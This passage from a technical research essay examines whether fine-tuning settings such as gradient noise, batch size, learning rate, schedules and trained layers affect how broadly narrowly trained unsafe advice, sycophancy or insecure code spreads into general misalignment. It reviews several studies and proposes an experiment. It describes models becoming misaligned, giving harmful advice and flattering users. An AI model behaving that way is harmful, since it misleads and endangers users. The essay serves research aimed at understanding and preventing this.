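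Curvature on general text may also explain why Azarbal and colleagues' KL penalty worked. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount $\delta$, the KL divergence from the original model is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$, where $F$ is the curvature matrix for the text used to compute the penalty. With the 1% figure above, a change of length 1 raises the divergence by 0.5 along the general habit but only 0.005 along the medical one. The broad solution is sharper on varied text, so a penalty computed on that text pushes training towards the narrow solution, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions has no such penalty.

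## Do batch size and learning rate change how broadly a behaviour spreads?

Researchers are still uncertain whether broad or narrow solutions are flatter, but they can test the argument's conclusion without knowing this, by fine-tuning a model with more or less gradient noise and measuring how far the behaviour spreads. In the studies described here, batch size and learning rate mostly change how much a model learns, which in turn affects how far the behaviour spreads. Any separate effect of noise would have to be fairly small, at least for bad advice, though no study here isolates it.

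### Comparing models that have learned equally well

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that after one pass over harmless instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave 23.6% harmful answers with a batch size of 16 but 16.1% with a batch size of 128. This doesn't isolate the effect of gradient noise, because the larger batch meant an eighth as many updates. The test also measured the loss of safety training rather than how broadly a new behaviour spread. A fair test of breadth compares models that show the behaviour equally often in-domain, since a setting that teaches the behaviour less will usually make it spread less.

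In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models under many training settings. The models had 7 to 14 billion weights and came from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families. They were trained on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or on sycophantic answers (which agree with whatever the user believes) about law or medicine. The researchers then compared how often each model showed the trained behaviour in the subject it was trained on and in others, such as cooking and home repairs.

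### One line for many training settings

For each pair of subjects, the two rates fell close to a straight line after a probit transformation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the in-domain and out-of-domain rates, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the line's intercept and slope. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

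Suppose the intercept is −0.5 and the slope is 0.8. An in-domain rate of 50% then gives $-0.5 + 0.8 \times 0 = -0.5$, or a rate of about 31% elsewhere. An in-domain rate of 84% gives about 0.3, or 62% elsewhere. The ratio of the two rates rises from 0.62 to 0.73, although both models are on the same line. A higher ratio therefore doesn't show that a setting has made the behaviour broader, which would require the setting to move the model off the line.

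A simple model shows where such a line could come from. Suppose training pushes the model towards unsafe answers with strength $u$ in-domain and $ku$ elsewhere. Each question has a threshold above which the model answers it unsafely, and the thresholds follow a bell curve with mean $m_1$ and spread $s_1$ in-domain, and $m_2$ and $s_2$ elsewhere. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}) = \frac{u-m_1}{s_1}, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \frac{ku-m_2}{s_2}$$

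Eliminating $u$ gives a straight line with slope $ks_1/s_2$. More training increases $u$ and moves the model along this line. Changing $k$, the share of the push that reaches other subjects, changes the slope. In the earlier toy model with a general habit and a medical one, gradient descent from zero keeps $k$ fixed at $1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the strength of the topic signal, so the learning rate and the number of steps change only $u$.

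For each of 14 pairs of subjects, Mukherjee and colleagues pooled results from all five models and many training settings. The fitted line explained at least 90% of the variance in every pair ($R^2 \ge 0.9$). They varied the learning rate from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ in all five models. In Qwen2.5-14B, they also varied the weight decay, batch size, number of passes through the data and training set size.

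Predicting a new model's behaviour was harder. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. Predicted rates were typically off by about 10 percentage points for both behaviours. OLMo-3 was the clearest exception, with a slope of 0.16 for medical questions after training on sports advice, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

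The judge in this study also used a broader definition of harm than the original emergent-misalignment judge. It labelled 25.4% of about 547,000 answers to medical and home-repair questions unsafe, compared with 4.3% under the original scoring. Most of the difference was advice that the original scoring didn't count as misaligned. The straight-line pattern also appeared under the original scoring, at lower rates, so it doesn't depend on which of the two scorings is used. But the study is mainly about how careless advice spreads, and none of its training data was insecure code.

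### What would change the slope

Constraining the weight change had little effect. In Qwen2.5-14B trained on medical advice, replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA at different ranks changed the slope by at most 0.13, as did changing the weight decay. This agrees with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that bad medical advice spread under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, though in their experiments insecure code did not.

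The choice of which layers to train mattered more. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training all layers.

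To show what these differences mean, the table below keeps the example's intercept of −0.5 and lowers its slope of 0.8 by 0.13 and by 0.28. The entries are out-of-domain rates:

| In-domain rate | Slope 0.80 | Slope 0.67 | Slope 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 62% | 57% | 51% |
| 98% | 87% | 81% | 71% |

A lower slope therefore helps only once the model has learned the behaviour well. In practice, the intercepts also differ, so Mukherjee and colleagues also compared pairs of runs whose in-domain rates were within two points of each other. Across all pairs, training the last three layers instead of the first three lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 points. Among pairs where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points.

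Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why depth matters. In the toy model's terms, later layers may receive a stronger topic signal, so training there can build a more specific habit. Depth made little difference to sycophancy, which spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. Still, the effect of depth on other behaviours shows that breadth can change at a fixed level of learning. A setting that left the slope and intercept unchanged would therefore have failed a test that layer depth passed.

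### Could the line hide an effect of noise?

The range of learning rates seems to count strongly against the noise hypothesis. A millionfold change in the learning rate is also a millionfold change in the noise-to-step ratio, yet the models stayed near one line. But a straight line could appear even if noise did affect breadth. Write $z_{\text{in}}$ and $z_{\text{out}}$ for the transformed rates, and suppose that

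$$z_{\text{out}} = \alpha + \beta z_{\text{in}} + \gamma\ln(\eta/B)$$

where $\gamma$ is the effect of noise at a fixed level of learning. If only the learning rate changes, in-domain learning usually increases with it, say as $z_{\text{in}} = a + b\ln\eta$. Substituting for $\ln\eta$ gives another straight line, with slope $\beta + \gamma/b$. The noise would make the line steeper without scattering the points around it.

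Changing the length of training helps separate the two effects. A longer run can reach the same in-domain rate at a lower learning rate, and so with less noise. If noise broadened the behaviour, it would spread less in longer runs than in shorter ones at the same in-domain rate. In Qwen2.5-14B, fits across training sets of 2,048 to 6,144 examples had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 for all five out-of-domain subjects, which suggests any such difference was small. But tripling the length of training lets the learning rate fall only to about a third, so the fits could have missed a weak effect of noise.

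Varying the batch size would be a better test, but the study contains little evidence about it. Mukherjee and colleagues tried batch sizes of 8, 16, 32 and 64 in one model with one random seed. Their appendix gives separate fits for LoRA rank, weight decay and training-set size, but not for batch size. They also used AdamW, a common version of Adam. An eightfold change in batch size under Adam changes the accumulated noise variance only about 2.8-fold for the same progress, by the earlier estimate.

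The number of updates also differed, since one pass over 2,048 examples takes 256 updates at a batch size of 8 and 32 at a batch size of 64. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary training settings don't give strong control over breadth separately from learning, but much weaker evidence about noise itself.

### A search over learning-rate schedules

If training could settle into several kinds of solution, a different learning-rate schedule might reach a narrower one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a solution by fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on risky financial advice with LoRA. They tried 29 schedules, according to the paper's conference abstract. Some lowered the learning rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

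They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score on other subjects. Such a run would have learned the financial advice at least as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. They recorded the largest difference in score among these pairs, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Test questions | Number of questions | Largest difference in alignment |
|---|---|---|
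| Original misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 |
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 |
| Questions about harm | 24 | 14.4 |
| Questions about harm | 320 | 1.5 |

The large differences on 24 questions were probably chance. 29 runs make 406 pairs, and picking the pair with the largest difference tends to select scores that were high or low by luck. The difference shrank as the number of questions grew. Zhang and colleagues found no schedule that led to a meaningfully better-aligned model at similar or lower loss.

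Training loss remained a good predictor of misalignment. On the 320 questions about harm, loss and alignment score had a correlation of 0.84, so runs that fitted the financial advice better were less aligned. In most of the other experiments, which included bad medical advice and insecure code, misalignment also rose as training loss fell. These results fit the single line, with loss in place of the in-domain rate.

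The search is a weaker test of noise than the number of schedules suggests. Under the earlier approximation, the noise accumulated for a given amount of progress is proportional to

$$\frac{\sum_k \eta_k^2}{\sum_k \eta_k}$$

where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$. For a schedule that falls from a peak $\eta_0$ to zero along a cosine curve, this ratio is $0.75\,\eta_0$. For a triangular wave between zero and the same peak, it is $0.67\,\eta_0$. These schedules look very different but differ by only about 11% in accumulated noise. The peak matters more, and the runs included learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$, a threefold difference.

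The timing of the noise might matter as well as its total amount. A cyclic schedule could knock the model out of a sharp minimum late in training, when a cosine schedule has almost no noise left. Zhang and colleagues found no sign in their search that a cyclic schedule changed breadth, but they did not measure sharpness, which they leave for future work. All 29 runs could have ended in equally flat solutions, in which case premise 2 fails, or in solutions of different flatness that were equally broad, in which case premise 4 fails.

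### When misalignment arrives late

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* seems to contradict the idea of a single line. In the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, the models learned most of the insecure-coding skill before the misalignment became significant. In five of them, Schreiber and Goldstein could have kept at least 90% of the skill by stopping training just before that point.

They also tested a lower learning rate in GPT-4o, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints. At 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of the insecure-coding skill. The alignment gap between this model and one trained on secure code shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale.

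Part of this delay could appear even if every checkpoint lay on one line. For example, on a line with an intercept of −2 and a slope of 1, in-domain rates of 16%, 50%, 84% and 98% give out-of-domain rates of about 0.1%, 2%, 16% and 52%. A model would show the narrow behaviour half the time before any misalignment was noticeable, and most of the misalignment would appear near the end of training.

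The test for misalignment can also miss small effects. Schreiber and Goldstein called a checkpoint safe if its difference from a model trained on secure code had a p-value of at least 0.05. With 720 answers per model, a difference of about 0.10 standard deviations reaches that threshold. The final effect in GPT-4o was 0.60 standard deviations on the same benchmark, so a checkpoint classified as safe could still have about a sixth of an effect that large.

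These two points don't explain every run. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 100% of the measured skill by step 8, when it still counted as safe. Its alignment later fell 4.4 points below that of the secure-code model. No linear relationship can produce such a large change out of domain if nothing changes in-domain. The coding test may have been too close to its ceiling to show further learning, since a rise from 99% to 99.9% is small in percentage terms but adds about 0.8 on the probit scale. With a slope of 1, however, that would raise an out-of-domain rate only from 1% to about 6%.

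Results on medical advice are closer to the single line. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became significantly misaligned. Eleven had at least one safe checkpoint, and the last safe checkpoint came, on average, after 38.6% of the total fall in training loss. No model had a safe checkpoint beyond the 90% point. The benchmark included questions about human safety, which partly overlap with medicine, so some of this early misalignment may have been in-domain.

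The two studies therefore mostly agree about bad advice, the only kind of unsafe data that Mukherjee and colleagues used. They may disagree about insecure code, where the skill and the misalignment can separate more. Even with medical data, some broader changes came late. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful on a test of common misconceptions. Six of those seven had a safe checkpoint, and on average the last safe checkpoint came after 88% of the fall in loss. One line for each pair of behaviours could fit both patterns if truthfulness had a lower intercept.

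Evidence from insecure code is mixed on whether early stopping can prevent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder every ten training steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in coding before step 40, but in alignment only after about step 40. From then on, both the insecure-coding skill and the misalignment kept increasing, so Betley and colleagues doubted that early stopping would be a simple remedy. Its success seems to depend on whether the skill has levelled off by the time misalignment starts to grow.

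### What late misalignment means for noise

If training reached a narrow solution and then drifted along a valley of perfect fits towards a flatter, broader one, the noise hypothesis would predict that the model learns the task first and becomes misaligned later. The GPT-4o result also fits this account. In the earlier theory of SGD with label noise, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value would make fitting the data about 33 times slower but drifting about 1,100 times slower, because the speed of drift is proportional to the square of the learning rate. The model could then learn nearly all of the skill while avoiding most of the misalignment.

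But the same thing would happen without any noise if misalignment takes more training than the skill does. At a much lower learning rate, the weights don't move as far in the same number of updates, which is similar to stopping early. Schreiber and Goldstein explain the result this way. Their open-model runs were also probably too short for slow drift to matter.

The two explanations make different predictions for longer training at the low learning rate. Misalignment should return after about 33 times as many updates if the distance covered is what matters, but after closer to 1,100 times as many if slow drift is responsible. Adam would change the exact figures, but the predictions are far enough apart to distinguish even if the estimates are quite inaccurate.

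### An experiment to separate noise from learning

A decisive experiment would vary only the gradient noise, compare models that had learned the narrow behaviour equally well, and measure both how broadly the behaviour spread and the curvature of the loss. Bad medical advice would be good training data because the behaviour models learn from it spreads reliably, even in models small enough to train many times.

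The obvious design, training with batch sizes of 4 and 128 at the same learning rate for the same number of updates, also changes how much data the models see and how often they see it. With a dataset of 6,000 examples, 375 updates use 1,500 examples at a batch size of 4 and go through the whole dataset eight times at 128.

The method that Li, Malladi and Arora used to test the SDE suggests a way around this. Each update draws 128 examples and splits them into two halves, with average gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$. The low-noise run uses the ordinary average of the two. The high-noise run uses

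$$3.28\,g_1 - 2.28\,g_2$$

The coefficients add up to 1, so the expected gradient is unchanged. Their squares add up to 16, compared with ½ for the ordinary average, so the noise variance is 32 times as large. This is the same variance as with a batch size of 4. Both runs see the same examples in the same order and make the same number of updates.

With Adam, the extra noise would also shorten the steps and so slow learning. Plain SGD avoids this problem. Alternatively, both runs could compute Adam's running average of squared gradients from the ordinary average of the two halves, so that the noise doesn't affect the step size.

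Researchers would then save checkpoints throughout training and plot the in-domain and out-of-domain rates on probit axes, as Mukherjee and colleagues did. The noise hypothesis predicts that high-noise runs have higher out-of-domain rates at the same in-domain rate. The comparison should focus on in-domain rates of about 20 to 80%, where the test can still detect changes in learning. Researchers would also need to train copies of the model on good advice, to measure what fine-tuning alone does at each noise level.

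Testing this would take many runs. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a 2025 post by the original team, lists batch size and learning rate among the settings worth testing, but warns that the amount of misalignment varies between models that differ only in their training seed. If the standard deviation between seeds were 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point effect of gradient noise with 80% probability would take about 16 seeds at each noise level. One or two seeds per level would be enough to detect only a very large effect.

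Researchers should measure the curvature of the loss on the medical training data, not on general text. Estimating both the Hessian's trace and average-case adaptive sharpness would show whether a difference in curvature depends on the scale of the weights. Researchers should also compare checkpoints with similar training losses, because a more confident model can look flatter under cross-entropy without being any simpler.

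Worst-case measures may be less informative, because they can't be used to rank models that all fail after the smallest change to their weights. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several language models performed after changes to their weights. Random changes up to a certain size had almost no effect. For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper estimated with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions left the safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. But small changes in the worst direction destroyed every ability tested, in every model.

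Chen and colleagues found that basins with flat floors appear mainly when answers are scored as right or wrong, or as safe or unsafe. The likelihood of the answers changes smoothly instead. Their method would therefore be useful for testing how robust the harmful behaviour is, but it can't replace measurements of the fine-tuning loss.

A second stage would test premise 4 more directly. Kaczér and colleagues showed that mixing in a little safe data can produce a narrow model. Researchers could compare the curvature of such a model with that of a broad one that has the same loss on the medical data, measuring curvature on that data alone. They could then continue training the narrow model without the safe data at both noise levels. If noise drives models towards broad solutions, the narrow model should become broad sooner in the high-noise run, even after the medical loss has stopped falling.

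The combination of results would show where the argument fails, if it does:

| Effect of more noise on curvature | Effect of more noise on breadth | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | Supports the noise hypothesis, if the broad models are also the flatter ones |
| Lower | None | Noise finds flatter solutions, but these are not broader |
| None | Higher | Noise affects breadth in some way other than through flatness |
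| None | None | Noise has little effect in a run of this length |

Even the first result would not prove that flatness causes breadth, since noise could change both separately. Training with SAM, or with a direct penalty on the trace, would help test whether it does. If flatness is the cause, these methods should also make the behaviour spread more broadly at the same in-domain rate, without extra noise.
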